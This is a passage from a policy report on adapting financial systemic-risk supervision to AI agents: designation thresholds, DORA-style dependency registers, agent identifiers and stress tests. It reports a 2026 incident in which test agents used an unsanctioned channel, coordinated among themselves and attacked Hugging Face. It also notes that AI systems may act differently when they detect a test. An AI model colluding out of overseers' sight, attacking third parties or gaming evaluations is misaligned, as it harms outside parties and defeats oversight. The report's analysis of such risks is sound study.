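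Article 51 would presume that a model above the training-compute threshold is systemic even if no company used it, and it could never cover the invoice library, because the library isn't a model. This is reasonable for a law aimed largely at what powerful models can do, but it makes Article 51 a poor guide to which node's failure would stop the most agents.

Rules for technology suppliers to the financial sector track connection much better. Under the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act, supervisors ask:

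- how a large-scale failure of the supplier would affect financial stability
- how important the financial firms that rely on it are
- whether those firms use it for critical functions
- how easily they could replace it

In November 2025 the European supervisory authorities named the first 19 critical suppliers, among them Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud and Microsoft. Specialist model developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic were not on the list, though some of the cloud companies also sell access to AI models. The law counts only dependence by financial firms, so the 1,000 companies' dependence on the gateway for their purchasing agents does not count if they make furniture or run hotels.

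Britain has a similar regime, in which the Treasury can designate suppliers whose failure could threaten the stability of the financial system or confidence in it. The detailed rules took effect in January 2025. A year later the Treasury had not designated any companies, and a parliamentary committee urged it to designate the major AI and cloud providers by the end of 2026.

*Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (Mehta, 2026), presented at a machine learning conference in July, copies the bank list most directly. It proposes a tier of "Systemically Important AI Institutions" for AI laboratories whose failure would have significant consequences for the wider AI ecosystem because of their capabilities, concentration of computing power or integration into other products. The requirements would depend on a laboratory's whole footprint rather than on any single model, and a separate set of risk metrics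 would determine how much testing and auditing it has to do.

Mehta regards Article 51 as the closest precedent, but the proposal uses the laboratory as its unit, which is closer to Basel. It names the three grounds without giving a formula for combining them, and only integration concerns connection. It would start with AI that laboratories use internally and leave products sold to others for a later phase, so it would not cover purchasing agents at first. Mehta concedes that banking needed decades of regulatory reporting before anyone could measure how interconnected banks were, and that the equivalent measurements for AI do not yet exist. A supervisor would need some kind of dependency register to fill in the middle columns of the table above.

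*Agentic AI, Retrieval-Augmented Generation, and the Institutional Turn* (Osmond, 2026) suggests closer scrutiny of agent systems that manage portfolios or payments above certain sums, by analogy with systemically important financial institutions, but it doesn't specify the sums. Relying on such a threshold would also repeat the fallacy of composition, because 1,000 small purchasing agents could each stay below it even if 600 of them ran on the same model.

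### A library that nobody owns

Suppose three volunteers maintain the invoice library. They sell nothing, have no company, and may never have heard of most of the 900 firms whose agents depend on their code.

The Basel formula would probably miss the library. The library has no exposures, debts or derivatives, so it would score only on substitutability. The Committee caps that category's score at 500 and counts it for a fifth of the total, so it can contribute at most 100, which is below the cut-off of 130. Even the sole provider of an essential service would therefore stay off the list if it scored nothing in the other categories, unless supervisors added it by judgement. The cap may be sensible for banks, which rarely score in only one category, but an AI version should drop it.

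Listing the library is easier than deciding what to require of its volunteers. If the authority required them to file reports and answer incidents within 24 hours, they could stop maintaining the library, and the 900 firms would depend on code that nobody maintains. Leaving the volunteers alone is also risky. In 2024 a programmer discovered a backdoor in XZ Utils, a compression library found in many Linux systems. The contributor who inserted the backdoor had spent about two years winning the trust of the library's overstretched maintainer.

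The duties therefore have to fall on others. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act already works this way for software security. Companies must check the free components they build into products they sell. Unpaid contributors have no such duty, and the foundations that support open-source projects have only light duties. An authority for agents could go further and make the larger users pay for maintenance. If a yearly security audit of the library cost $90,000, no single firm would have much reason to buy it, but a levy on all 900 firms would cost each one $100.

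Users can also reduce their exposure by staggering updates. If all 900 agents install each new version on the day it appears, a faulty version reaches all of them, but if half wait a week, it reaches only 450, provided somebody notices the fault in time. Firms that wait would also get urgent security fixes a week late, so the authority would have to exempt those fixes from the delay.

Publishing the list also shows attackers which libraries to target. Download counts for popular libraries are often public already, so the list may reveal little that a determined attacker could not find out. It would reveal more if it included the names of hospitals or banks that use each library, but an authority could keep those names confidential.

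### Gaming, rescue and entrenchment

Any fixed threshold gives companies an incentive to stay just below it. A developer could stop training at 9 × 10²⁴ operations, avoid the presumption in Article 51 and sell the model to the same 600 companies. Mehta proposes letting thresholds move with the industry's recent progress, which makes it harder to time a release around them, and tightening controls immediately if a model crosses a danger line set in advance. Moving thresholds also make it harder for honest developers to plan.

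Some avoidance is welcome, however. The Basel Committee wants its surcharges to discourage banks from becoming more systemically important. Similarly, if the gateway turned away customers until 500 agents depended on it instead of 800, an outage would stop 300 fewer agents, as the supervisor intended. But the developer that trims its training compute changes its legal status without making anyone less dependent on it. This is a good reason to base the threshold on dependence wherever a supervisor can measure it.

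Another worry is that investors will treat a place on the list as a promise of rescue. If they believe the government will save a company, they lend to it at lower rates and watch it less closely, so it can take more risks. This could happen with an AI developer that was losing money while thousands of firms relied on its model. The usual reply is that people expect a rescue because the company is important, whether or not it is on a list, and that designation at least makes it pay for precautions. The American council's 2026 proposal counts the loss of any "too big to fail" subsidy as a benefit of designation.

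That reply is weaker for AI than for banks. A bank surcharge adds capital that can absorb losses, so the bank is less likely to need rescuing, whereas extra audits don't give a developer more money. A central bank can lend to a bank that is short of cash, but a government loan to a developer would not fix a faulty model. Customers who mistook designation for a guarantee of service might not arrange an alternative.

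Designation could also strengthen the large companies it is meant to restrain. Mehta warns of compliance moats, where rules cost so much that only large laboratories can afford to follow them, and proposes making requirements proportional to a developer's capability and footprint. In American finance, by contrast, Sullivan & Cromwell recall that the 2012 guidance raised concerns about putting designated companies at a disadvantage, because undesignated companies could sell the same products without the extra costs.

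Either effect is possible with agents, depending largely on how buyers interpret the label. If the 100 firms that use model C decide that a supervised supplier must be safer and switch to A, then A's share rises from 600 agents to 700 and the common exposure increases. Britain's rules for critical third parties try to prevent this by forbidding a designated supplier from suggesting that its status means regulators endorse it.

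## Reporting and mapping how agents depend on one another

The scores for the purchasing agents relied on invented figures for how many agents use each model, gateway and library. To score real nodes, a supervisor would have to collect the actual figures. Bank supervisors lacked similar data in 2008 and spent more than a decade trying to collect it.

### What banks had to start reporting

When Lehman Brothers failed in September 2008, it had more than 900,000 open derivatives (contracts whose value depends on the price of something else). Most were private deals between two firms, so no authority had a list of who stood to lose. Even the firms involved had trouble adding up their losses, because Lehman had thousands of subsidiaries and a bank might have recorded the same one under several names.

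Governments first standardized how companies are identified. In 2012 the G20 backed the legal entity identifier, a 20-character code unique to each company. More than two million companies now have one, and since 2017 they have also had to report who their parent companies are. A supervisor can therefore combine reports from many firms without guessing whether two names mean the same company.

The G20 had also promised in September 2009 that firms would report all privately traded derivatives to trade repositories, which are central databases of these contracts. Firms in the European Union began reporting in February 2014. Both sides had to report each trade, and in the early years their reports often didn't match.

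Large-exposure reports took longer still. A Basel Committee standard, published in 2014 and in effect since 2019, requires a bank to report any exposure to one borrower that reaches 10% of its core capital, and normally caps the exposure at 25%. Companies that would probably fail together count as one borrower, for instance when one makes most of its sales to the other. This grouping rule would also work well for agents. If 30 of a hotel chain's 40 agents run on the same model, the chain depends heavily on that model, even if it bought the agents from four vendors and thinks it has spread its risk.

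Gaps in reporting remained long after the G20's 2009 promise. In March 2021 the investment firm Archegos collapsed after betting on the same few shares through several banks. Each bank knew about its own contracts with Archegos but not about the other banks' contracts, and together they lost more than $10 billion. American firms did not have to report that type of contract until November 2021.

### Supply, interaction and similarity

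A map of an agent ecosystem would have to cover three kinds of link:

- A supply link exists when an agent needs something to run, such as a model or a cloud service. In the example, 600 purchasing agents have a supply link to model A.
- An interaction link exists when agents message, call or pay each other. A false message about an urgent payment travels along such a link.
- A similarity link exists when agents would react alike without any contact. Agents on different models that all read the same news of a shortage, and all order three months' supplies, have only this link.

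Banks' reports mainly cover interactions, because both parties to a trade or loan keep records of it. The reports can also reveal some similarity, since a complete repository of them would show that ten funds had made the same bet. Among agents, supply links are the easiest to find because they usually leave a contract and a bill. Interactions are harder to find because two agents can exchange a message without anyone filing a report.

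The Financial Stability Board (2025) has suggested indicators that authorities could use to monitor AI in finance. Bloomberg Law's *AI’s Growth Leaves Financial Regulators Struggling to Catch Up* (2025) quotes the Board's warning that dependence on suppliers and correlations between markets are among the hardest risks to monitor. So even in finance, authorities have trouble measuring these dependencies and correlations.

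### The DORA register

The closest working model is the register that financial firms must keep under the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA). The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/2956* (2024) sets out its 15 linked tables. Suppose a bank uses an agent to approve small loans, and buys access to model A through a cloud company. The bank would have to enter:

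- **The companies.** The bank gives its own legal entity identifier and the cloud company's, along with the cloud company's ultimate parent. Suppliers in the EU may use a European company number instead.
- **The contract.** The bank assigns a reference number and enters the yearly cost and the start and end dates. If the service supports a critical or important function, it adds the notice periods, the governing law and the countries where the supplier stores and processes data.
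- **The service.** The bank picks one of 19 codes, such as data analysis or software-as-a-service.
- **The function.** The bank names the activity that the service supports, here lending, and states whether it is critical and within how many hours it should be running again.
- **The reliance.** For a critical function, the bank chooses from four levels. The highest, "full reliance", means that a disruption would stop or damage the function immediately, severely and for a long time.
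- **The supply chain.** The cloud company gets rank 1, the developer of model A gets rank 2, and a company that supplies the developer gets rank 3. Each subcontractor's entry also names the company that receives its service, so a supervisor can put the chain back together.
- **The way out.** For a critical function, the bank rates how hard the supplier would be to replace and how hard it would be to bring the work in-house. It also gives the date of the last audit and states whether it has an exit plan and an alternative supplier.

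Every bank identifies suppliers by the same codes, so a supervisor can merge the registers and count how many banks depend on the developer of model A, including banks that never signed a contract with it. The European authorities use this information each year to designate critical suppliers.

The register would still miss much of what matters about agents. It identifies companies, not models, and none of its 19 service codes is for AI. A supervisor might learn that 40 banks depend on one developer without learning that 30 of them run the same version of its model. Banks have to list subcontractors mainly for critical functions, so a model behind thousands of minor uses could go unnoticed. The register also traces dependencies through contracts, so it would probably omit a free library used without one, like the library that reads invoices for 900 purchasing agents.

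Two smaller details also weaken it. Firms write their own definitions of "low", "medium" and "high" impact, so the same answer from two banks may mean different things. A bank must say whether it has found an alternative supplier, but it doesn't have to name that supplier. If banks had to name it, a supervisor could spot when everyone who uses supplier A has picked supplier B as the fallback.

Completing the register correctly is hard. ESMA (2024), the EU's securities markets authority, reports that only 6.5% of the registers passed every quality check in a 2024 trial with almost 1,000 firms. Half of the rest failed fewer than five of the 116 checks. According to Linklaters' *EU says good quality DORA registers are within reach*, 86% of the errors were missing mandatory entries. Firms took part voluntarily and on a best-efforts basis, so compulsory reports should be better.

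DORA also makes firms report major incidents, which gives supervisors a way to check the registers. Regulation Tomorrow's *ESAs issue first report on DORA major ICT related incidents* (2026) notes that almost a third of these incidents started with a third party, though reporting practices still differ between countries and sectors. The law firm Pillsbury reports that the European authorities expect to analyse the incidents together with the registers. If a bank rated its reliance on a supplier as low but stopped lending when that supplier failed, the comparison would show that the rating was wrong.

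### Identifiers and logs for agents

A company code is too coarse for agents because one company may run thousands of them. *Visibility into AI Agents* (Alan Chan and colleagues, 2024) examines agent identifiers, real-time monitoring and activity logs as ways to find out where agents are in use and who is using them. *IDs for AI Systems* (Chan and colleagues, 2024) proposes giving each running instance of a system an identifier. Anyone dealing with the instance could then look up information such as its safety certificates or whom to contact if it malfunctions. Participants in the Canadian workshop behind OSFI's *FIFAI II* also recommended distinct digital identities for agents.

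A legal entity identifier can last as long as the company, but a furniture maker might start a new copy of its purchasing agent every morning. An identifier for each copy would be of little use to a supervisor unless it pointed to things that last longer, such as the owner, the model version and the instructions. A register of these identifiers would show supply links, such as which model an agent runs on, but not which agents deal with each other.

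Activity logs could show how agents depend on one another, because they record what an agent received and what it did. If every message carried the sender's identifier, a supervisor could match the sender's log with the receiver's, much as trade repositories match the two reports of one trade. Without common identifiers, the logs would be hard to link, as the records of Lehman's subsidiaries were.

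But the volume would be far greater than in banking. If each of the 1,000 purchasing agents sent 200 messages a day, the senders' logs alone would grow by 73 million entries a year. A supervisor would do better to collect totals of how often each pair of agents was in contact, and ask for the messages themselves only after an incident.

### Links between laboratories

Mehta looks further up the supply chain, at how AI laboratories are connected. The proposal would have a government coordinator watch six channels:

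- shared model architectures and checkpoints (saved copies of a model's training)
- overlapping sources of training data
- common computing and cloud providers
- shared safety tests and frameworks for building agents
- common dependence on outside tools
- staff who move from one laboratory to another

Mehta compares these channels to the loans between banks and the assets that many banks hold in common. Cloud providers, tools and frameworks are supply links. Architectures, training data and safety tests mostly create similarity, since laboratories that rely on the same test may all miss the same fault. Staff who move between laboratories take their methods with them, which also makes the laboratories more alike. None of the channels covers agents that message or pay each other.

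The coordinator would also look for similarities in the results. One warning sign would be the same class of jailbreak (a way of getting a model to ignore its restrictions) working on models from two or more laboratories in the same reporting period. The coordinator could detect this without knowing why the models are alike, but only after the jailbreak had worked at least twice.

### A minimal report for one purchasing agent

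A report on one agent could be much shorter than a DORA register. The table uses invented details to show what the furniture maker might file.

| Entry | Example | Kind of link | In the DORA register? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owner | Furniture maker, with its legal entity identifier | None | Yes |
| Agent | Identifier and date of last change | None | No |
| Base model | Model A, version 4, through a cloud company | Supply | Companies only |
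| Other nodes | Payment gateway, invoice library | Supply | Gateway yes, library probably not |
| Time to replace each node | Model: same day; gateway: five days; library: three days | Supply | Only a four-level rating |
| Fallback | Model B; no second gateway | Supply | Name optional |
| Permissions | May spend $20,000 without approval | None | No |
| Contacts | Sales agents of 12 named suppliers | Interaction | No |
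| Source of instructions | Standard template from a deployer | Similarity | No |

With 1,000 of these reports, a supervisor could fill in the scoring example's dependence and replacement columns with reported data instead of invented entries. If all 600 owners using model A named B as their fallback, the supervisor would see the shared backup plan before any outage.

The report is least useful for judging how similarly agents will behave. Shared instructions might make agents act alike, but agents with different instructions and models can still react to the same news in the same way. A supervisor could discover this only by watching what agents do or by testing many of them in the same situation.

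### Links that no report would contain

Owners can report only the links they know about. In July 2026 OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on a difficult cybersecurity test and meant them to work independently, according to Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026). Greenblatt's (2026) summary of findings by investigators from METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety research groups, says that about 1,200 agents in separate test environments used an unsanctioned message board, and about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. Axios reports that the agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files and built a hierarchy in which one agent assigned jobs to the others.

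If OpenAI had filed an honest report on each agent the day before the test, every entry under "contacts" would have been blank, and the map would have shown 1,200 agents with no interaction links.

This was an extreme test, and it does not show how often agents in ordinary business make contacts their owners never planned. But ordinary agents can also form new links while they run, by recruiting other AI systems, and Reed and colleagues warn that some of these systems may be untrustworthy. A purchasing agent might recruit a translation agent to read one contract and stop using that agent an hour later, long before the next report is due.

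Logs are more useful here than declarations. The outside investigators reconstructed events from the agents' transcripts and messages, which Axios reports took six days. It helped that one company ran all the agents. If 1,200 owners in different countries had each held one log, collecting the records could have taken far longer. Even six days is too slow for a bank run that unfolds in minutes. Participants in OSFI's workshop suggested that supervisors use AI to map dependencies in real time, but the AI would still need access to the data.

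### Secrecy, privacy, attackers and cost

Companies have reasons to keep their dependencies secret. Reed and colleagues think commercial confidentiality is the most likely reason AI suppliers don't share what they know about risks. Banks raise similar concerns about their trading positions, and supervisors respond by keeping the reports confidential. Confidential reporting may satisfy a company such as a furniture maker, but it's harder to apply to training data. Mehta wants laboratories to report without giving up commercially sensitive details, yet the coordinator can't compare sources of training data without learning something about them. Laboratories could submit coded fingerprints of their data, which would reveal overlaps but keep most of the contents hidden.

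Logs raise the larger privacy problem. A purchasing agent's log contains prices and suppliers, and a personal assistant's may contain medical appointments and private messages. Letting owners or deployers keep the logs, and supervisors request them after an incident, would protect privacy better than a central archive, but an owner at fault might delete the logs first. Mehta also warns that a government could use a reporting system to spy on laboratories or punish those that fall out of favour. The proposed safeguards include legal limits on how officials may use the data, penalties for breaking those limits, and an expiry date unless the legislature renews the system.

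A full map would also help attackers. Someone who stole the 1,000 reports would know which firms had no second gateway and how much each agent could spend without approval. A supervisor could reduce the damage by storing the firms' names separately from their dependencies. It needs only totals to score the nodes, and could look up the names when it had to warn the firms that use a faulty node.

The supervisor can also collect less data. The three model developers and the gateway already have customer records, so four filings could cover 1,800 of the 2,700 dependencies in the example. The other 900 are on the invoice library, whose volunteers don't know who uses it. Developers that sell through cloud companies would also need those companies' records. None of these companies could say how quickly a customer could switch.

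A sample may be enough to measure how heavily agents depend on one model. If the supervisor picked 100 of the 1,000 owners at random, its estimate of the share that runs on model A would usually be within about nine percentage points of the true 60%. That is accurate enough to show heavy dependence, at a tenth of the reporting cost. A sample is much worse for following contagion. Even if each of the 100 owners listed all its agent's contacts, the supervisor would see only about 19% of the links between agents, and an outbreak could easily spread through the rest.

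## Supervisory stress tests for populations of agents

A complete map of dependencies would show that 600 purchasing agents run on model A, but not what their owners would do if A went wrong or whether those reactions would make things worse. Bank supervisors study this kind of question with stress tests, which estimate how banks would fare in a hypothetical crisis.

### The steps of a bank stress test

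The American test of spring 2009 became the model for later ones. Investors did not know which big banks could survive the recession, so the Federal Reserve and other regulators examined the 19 largest at the same time. They took five steps:

1. They wrote a scenario, a recession deeper than most forecasters expected. House prices fell by 22% in 2009 and unemployment averaged 10.3% in 2010.
2. They projected losses. Each bank estimated what it would lose over two years, and the regulators checked and adjusted the estimates. The total came to about $600 billion.
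3. They set a pass mark. At the end of 2010 each bank had to have common equity, the most reliable form of capital, worth at least 4% of its assets, with riskier assets counting for more.
4. They published the results bank by bank. Ten of the 19 fell short, by about $75 billion in total.
5. They required a remedy. The ten banks had six months to raise the money, and the Treasury promised to provide whatever they could not raise from investors.

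Nine of the ten weak banks reached their capital targets on time. If the regulators had published the shortfalls without a plan for filling them, lenders might have pulled their money out of all ten. Today the annual American test sets part of each large bank's capital requirement, so a bank that loses more in the scenario normally has to hold more capital.

A stress test can also give false reassurance. In July 2010 only seven of 91 European banks failed an EU-wide test. The large Irish banks that took part passed, and four months later Ireland needed an international rescue, mainly because of its banks.

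### Scenario, sensitivity and reverse tests

The 2009 exercise was a scenario test, in which several things go wrong at once. In a sensitivity test, the tester changes one thing, such as interest rates, and holds the rest constant. In a reverse test, the tester starts from the bank's failure and works back to the events that could cause it.

Sensitivity tests are easy to run, but they can badly understate the damage from an attack on AI agents. Nagaraj and Lee note that one attack can make harmful actions more likely, hide them from the people who could undo them, and give the agent access to more systems. In their illustration, the expected loss was 2.1 times the figure they got by multiplying the averages of these three factors, which treats the factors as independent. Attacks occurred in only 3% of the simulated episodes but triggered 98% of the worst 1%. The inputs are invented, but varying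 one factor at a time would miss this effect whatever the true numbers are.

### Testing firms together

In 2009 the regulators tested 19 banks separately and added up the results, so no bank had to respond to what the others did. All ten banks in the earlier bond-selling example would have passed a test like that.

The Bank of England tried to include such reactions in its system-wide exploratory scenario, which ran from 2023 to 2024. About 50 banks, insurers, pension funds, hedge funds, other investment funds and clearing houses took part. The Bank gave them all the same sudden market shock, lasting ten working days, and they reported what they would sell, buy and borrow. The Bank then combined the answers, told the participants how their collective behaviour had changed conditions, and asked again.

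The Bank of England published the findings in November 2024. The participants' reactions amplified the original shock. The market for British government bonds coped better than in the 2022 crisis, largely because pension funds that invest with borrowed money had built up larger reserves since then. Sterling corporate bonds came under more strain, since many participants wanted to sell and few wanted to buy. Some funds had also planned to borrow more from banks than the banks were willing to lend. Each fund's plan looked reasonable until the Bank compared it with the banks' plans. Purchasing agents that share a backup model would have the same kind of problem.

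### What makes a test supervisory

To serve as a supervisory test, a simulation of AI agents needs a common scenario, because a supervisor can't add up results from firms that each imagined a different crisis. It also needs a judge who is independent of the firms. According to Nagaraj and Lee's summary of American guidance on model risk, this takes reviewers with the competence to find flaws, an incentive to look for them and enough influence to get them fixed. Finally, firms that fail must be required to act on the result.

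A developer's evaluation of its own model usually has none of these features, since the developer chooses the test, grades it and decides how to respond. Outside evaluators add independence, but they normally can't force a developer to change anything. Academic simulations may be informative without being supervisory. Mint's *Recall Black Monday?* describes one by four economists at the European Central Bank that didn't require any fund manager to change anything. In it, AI agents decided whether to pull money out of a mutual fund. Agents that learned by trial and error tended to make the same decision, whereas language models disagreed about what the others would do.

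By this standard, even the Bank of England's exercise was only partly supervisory. It had a common scenario and an independent judge, but no pass mark for individual firms and no automatic remedy.

### What British authorities have done about AI

In January 2026 a committee of British MPs recommended in *Artificial intelligence in financial services* (Treasury Committee, 2026) that the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which supervises conduct in financial markets, run AI-specific stress tests to prepare firms for market shocks caused by automated systems. The Committee set an end-of-2026 deadline for two other measures, but not for the stress tests. One is the designation of AI and cloud providers. The other, according to Insurance Journal's *Britain Needs ‘AI Stress Tests’ for Financial Services, Lawmakers Say* (2026), is FCA guidance on consumer protection and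 on how well senior managers must understand their AI systems.

The Committee accused the regulators of a "wait and see" approach. Sarah Breeden, the Bank's deputy governor for financial stability, rejected this in a letter of 1 April, *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services* (Breeden, 2026). She agreed that stress tests and scenario analysis were valuable and described three pieces of work:

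- The Bank was analysing scenarios for how AI investment and adoption might affect the economy and core financial markets, which would feed into its wider stress tests.
- It was working to include AI scenarios in cyber and operational tests of the financial sector.
- With foreign counterparts, it was developing simulations to find out when AI trading agents would herd and so deepen a crisis. This work could also explore whether changes to the agents' objectives would reduce herding.

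The simulations come closest to testing a population of agents. The economic scenarios serve a different purpose, because a fall in the value of AI companies could hurt even banks that use no agents. Breeden did not mention a pass mark for the simulations or a remedy for a bad result. She also reported that financial firms had not yet adopted agents in a way that threatened the system, though the risk could grow quickly. That is a reasonable argument for starting with simulations, but it weakens as adoption rises.

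*Bank of England Says it Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System* (Bruce, 2026) reported that the Committee's chair, Meg Hillier, was partly satisfied with the Bank and more critical of the Treasury. In June, Central Banking's *Agentic AI's 'step change' poses systemic cyber risks* reported that Breeden thought supervisors should stress-test disruptions affecting several firms at once.

The Bank was still only considering an AI stress test in October, according to Claims Journal's *Bank of England Considers Stress Testing AI's Effect on the Financial Sector* (2026). In November, its Financial Policy Committee examined what might happen when agents at different institutions interact or respond to similar information. The committee warned that such agents could amplify market volatility and cash shortages, according to Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026). As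 of early December 2026, no results from a supervisory test of AI agents appear to have been published.

Andrew Bailey, the Bank of England's governor, argues that understanding, testing and finding credible points of intervention should come before formal regulation, according to the Straits Times' *AI valuations could see ‘sharper correction’, Bank of England warns*. This order makes sense for simulations. But if firms must fix the problems a test finds, the test is already a form of regulation, so the Bank can't complete it until it has the power to require those fixes.

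### The Macroprudential AI Stress Test

*Artificial Intelligence and Systemic Risk* (Meng and Chen, 2026) contains the most detailed proposal for such a test. In its "Macroprudential AI Stress Test", supervisors would simulate an extreme error that reaches every AI-using investor at once, measure how similar the investors' models are, and trace the effects through further rounds of trading. Firms whose models were highly correlated with others' would then have to hold extra capital.

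Between tests, supervisors would track an AI Monoculture Index:

index = φ × ρ × β

where φ is the share of investors that use AI, ρ is how closely their signals agree, and β is how strongly AI predictions feed back into the values they are meant to predict. Meng and Chen estimate these at 0.70, 0.60 and 0.28, which makes the index about 0.12.

In Meng and Chen's model, losses in a crisis are multiplied by 1/(1 − r), where r is the index divided by the price impact of trading. With an index of 0.12 and a price impact of 0.8, r is 0.15 and losses are 18% larger. With the same index and a price impact of 0.4, r is 0.30 and losses are 43% larger. So a supervisor who watched only the index could not tell a mild problem from a serious one. Meng and Chen estimate that the extra losses range from 18% to 54%.

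Meng and Chen stress that their proposals depend on the model and its calibration. The weakest estimate is the feedback term β, which they infer from how long share prices stay away from estimates of fundamental value. These gaps could also persist because investors are learning sensibly from new information. There is evidence of growing similarity, but it is indirect. A measure of how alike large investors' portfolios are rose from 0.089 before late 2016 to 0.100 afterwards, on a scale where 1 means identical. AI may have caused the increase, but Meng and Chen acknowledge they can't rule out other explanations.

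The index would also be a poor guide outside financial markets. It is zero whenever β is zero, however many agents share a model. If a faulty update to model A stopped 600 purchasing agents without any feedback through prices, the index would stay at zero. Extra capital would be an odd remedy too, since a furniture maker has no capital requirement to raise.

### A faulty update to model A

A test for the purchasing agents could use the two rounds of the Bank of England's exercise and add a pass mark and a remedy. In one possible scenario, the developer of A installs a new version for all 600 agents at nine on Monday morning. The new version confuses single items with boxes, so 5% of orders are far too large, but nothing crashes and no alarm goes off.

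The developer would supply a deliberately damaged copy of A, and the companies would run copies of their agents against simulated suppliers. Agents are easier to test than banks in one respect, because a supervisor can repeat the same Monday a hundred times and see how much the results vary. The copies don't show what people would do, so the companies would also have to report how they would notice the fault and what they would do next.

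The results, with invented figures, might look like this:

| Measure | First round: each company alone | Second round: all together | Pass mark | Remedy after a fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong orders that nobody can cancel | 300 | 300 | At most 200 | The developer of A must release updates in stages |
| Companies that cannot order after 24 hours | 60 | 200 | At most 100 | Some companies must arrange a fallback other than B |

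The 600 agents each place five orders an hour, and 150 of those 3,000 orders are wrong. The owners take four hours to notice and stop the agents. By then the agents have placed 600 wrong orders, and suppliers have shipped half of them.

The owners then look for a replacement. As in the scoring example, 60 cannot replace A within a day. The other 540 all name model B as their fallback, and in the first round the supervisor has no reason to object to any of these plans. But B can serve only 700 agents and already serves 300, so it has room for 400 more. In the second round, the supervisor tells the owners that B is full, and another 140 companies have no way to order. The system would have passed on this measure if the test had stopped after the first round.

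If the developer had first given the update to only 30 agents, it would have caused 30 wrong orders in four hours instead of 600. The fault might be harder to notice among 30 agents, so this first stage should last longer than owners are likely to take to detect it. 100 of the 540 companies could also reduce demand on B, the fallback, by arranging for staff to place orders by hand. The other 440 would turn to B, which would have to refuse 40. Including the 60 that had no replacement, 100 companies would be unable to order, which just meets the pass mark.

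Deciding which 100 companies should make this arrangement is harder, because each would rather keep B as its fallback and let the others pay for trained staff. The supervisor could choose the companies with the fewest orders, which could switch to manual work most cheaply, and make the rest share the cost. It would then rerun the scenario to check that the remedies worked.

### Working backwards from a failure

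The obvious weakness of this test is that somebody had to think of the faulty update. Nagaraj and Lee argue that reverse tests are especially useful for AI agents because people generally can't list the dangerous scenarios in advance. The OpenAI incident of July 2026 supports their argument, since few testers would have thought of supposedly isolated agents organising an attack together.

For the purchasing agents, a reverse test might start from a day on which 300 companies cannot order supplies. Using the earlier figures, the supervisor could find at least three ways to get there:

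- The payment gateway fails for more than a day, which strands the 480 companies that could not replace it in time.
- A fault in the invoice library strands 600 companies for the same reason.
- Model A fails while B has room for only 600 agents instead of 700. B then turns away 240 of the 540 companies that want to switch, and the 60 without a replacement bring the total to 300.

The first two are worse than the faulty update, but a supervisor who began with the most used model would not have tested either. The third would suggest a cheap precaution, banning maintenance work on B in the hours after A updates.

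The supervisor then has to decide which of these routes deserves attention. Bank tests use scenarios that are "severe but plausible", and so ignore events that are too unlikely. Nagaraj and Lee instead propose ranking attacks on agents by their cost to the attacker, because an attacker can deliberately cause an event that would almost never happen by chance. Corrupting a library that three volunteers maintain may be much cheaper than breaking into a large developer, so it should rank high even if it has never happened.

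Reverse tests still require some imagination, because someone has to decide which failures to start from. The number of combinations to search also grows quickly with the number of nodes. Five nodes can fail in only 31 combinations, but among 500 nodes there are about 125,000 pairs and 21 million groups of three. A supervisor can trace a failure back only through links that it knows about or can discover by running the agents, so gaps in the dependency reports would become gaps in the test.

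### Scoring harm and keeping results current

A bank stress test ends with a capital ratio, which can combine losses from bad mortgages, trading and lawsuits because all are measured in money. Agents can cause harm that has no agreed price. Nagaraj and Lee see no defensible way to convert between a dollar, an exposed customer record and a breach of the rules. They would require a system to meet a separate limit for each kind of harm, plus a very low limit on the probability of an irreversible disaster.

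The purchasing test has two pass marks for the same reason. A supervisor can use them to decide which systems pass, but not to rank two systems when one loses more money and the other exposes more data. Counting companies also hides differences between them. One hospital running out of anaesthetic is far more serious than a hundred furniture makers being unable to order for a day, so hospitals would need a stricter limit of their own.

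Bank tests also take months, which is acceptable because a bank's loans change slowly. A developer may replace a model within weeks, so a supervisor might publish results for a version that nobody uses any more. Reed and colleagues note that an agent's behaviour can also drift as it interacts with other systems, even without a new version. The best response is probably to run short automatic tests on each new version and save the full exercise for things that change less often, such as fallback plans, update procedures and spare capacity. Model B, for example, would have run short of capacity whichever version of model A had failed.

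Nagaraj and Lee also warn that an AI system may behave differently when it detects a test. Developers have their own reasons to prepare for the test rather than for real trouble. If the faulty update always involves confusing items with boxes, they will train their models to handle boxes. They may then all neglect the same other faults, which would make their models more alike. A supervisor could limit this by publishing the general type of failure and the pass marks in advance, but keeping the details secret and changing them each time. Developers would object that they can't prepare fairly for a secret test, as banks have complained about the Federal Reserve's stress tests.

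## Why bank capital has no exact counterpart for AI agents

A bank that fails a stress test can usually fix the problem by raising more capital. The owner of an AI agent has no obvious equivalent. Nagaraj and Lee argue that none can exist, because capital works only if all losses are measured in the same unit, money held against one loss can absorb any other, and a later payment can make up for the loss. They think harm from agents meets none of these conditions. They are right about some harms, but capital could cover many of the others.

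### What capital absorbs

Every bank loses money on some of its loans every year. The Basel Committee's *An Explanatory Note on the Basel II IRB Risk Weight Functions* (2005) calls the average of these losses the expected loss. Banks cover it with the interest they charge and money they set aside. Capital is meant to absorb unexpected loss, which is the amount by which losses in a bad year exceed the average.

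The expected loss on a loan is the product of three numbers:

expected loss = PD × LGD × EAD

PD is the probability that the borrower defaults within a year. LGD, the loss given default, is the share of the debt that the bank fails to recover. EAD, the exposure at default, is the amount the borrower owes when it defaults, including any unused credit it is likely to draw before then. On a $1 million loan with a PD of 1% and an LGD of 40%, the expected loss is $4,000.

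Setting aside $4,000 per loan would not keep a bank safe, because defaults cluster in recessions. A bank with 1,000 of these loans has 10 defaults in an average year and loses $4 million. The Basel formula assumes that about 14% of such borrowers default in the worst year in a thousand, which would cost the bank $56 million. The bank could hold enough capital to survive every borrower defaulting at once, but the Basel Committee considers this wasteful because the money could finance something useful. The Committee therefore sets capital at the 99.9th percentile of losses, so that a bank's losses should exceed its capital about once in a thousand years. It chose such a high level partly to allow for errors in the banks' own estimates.

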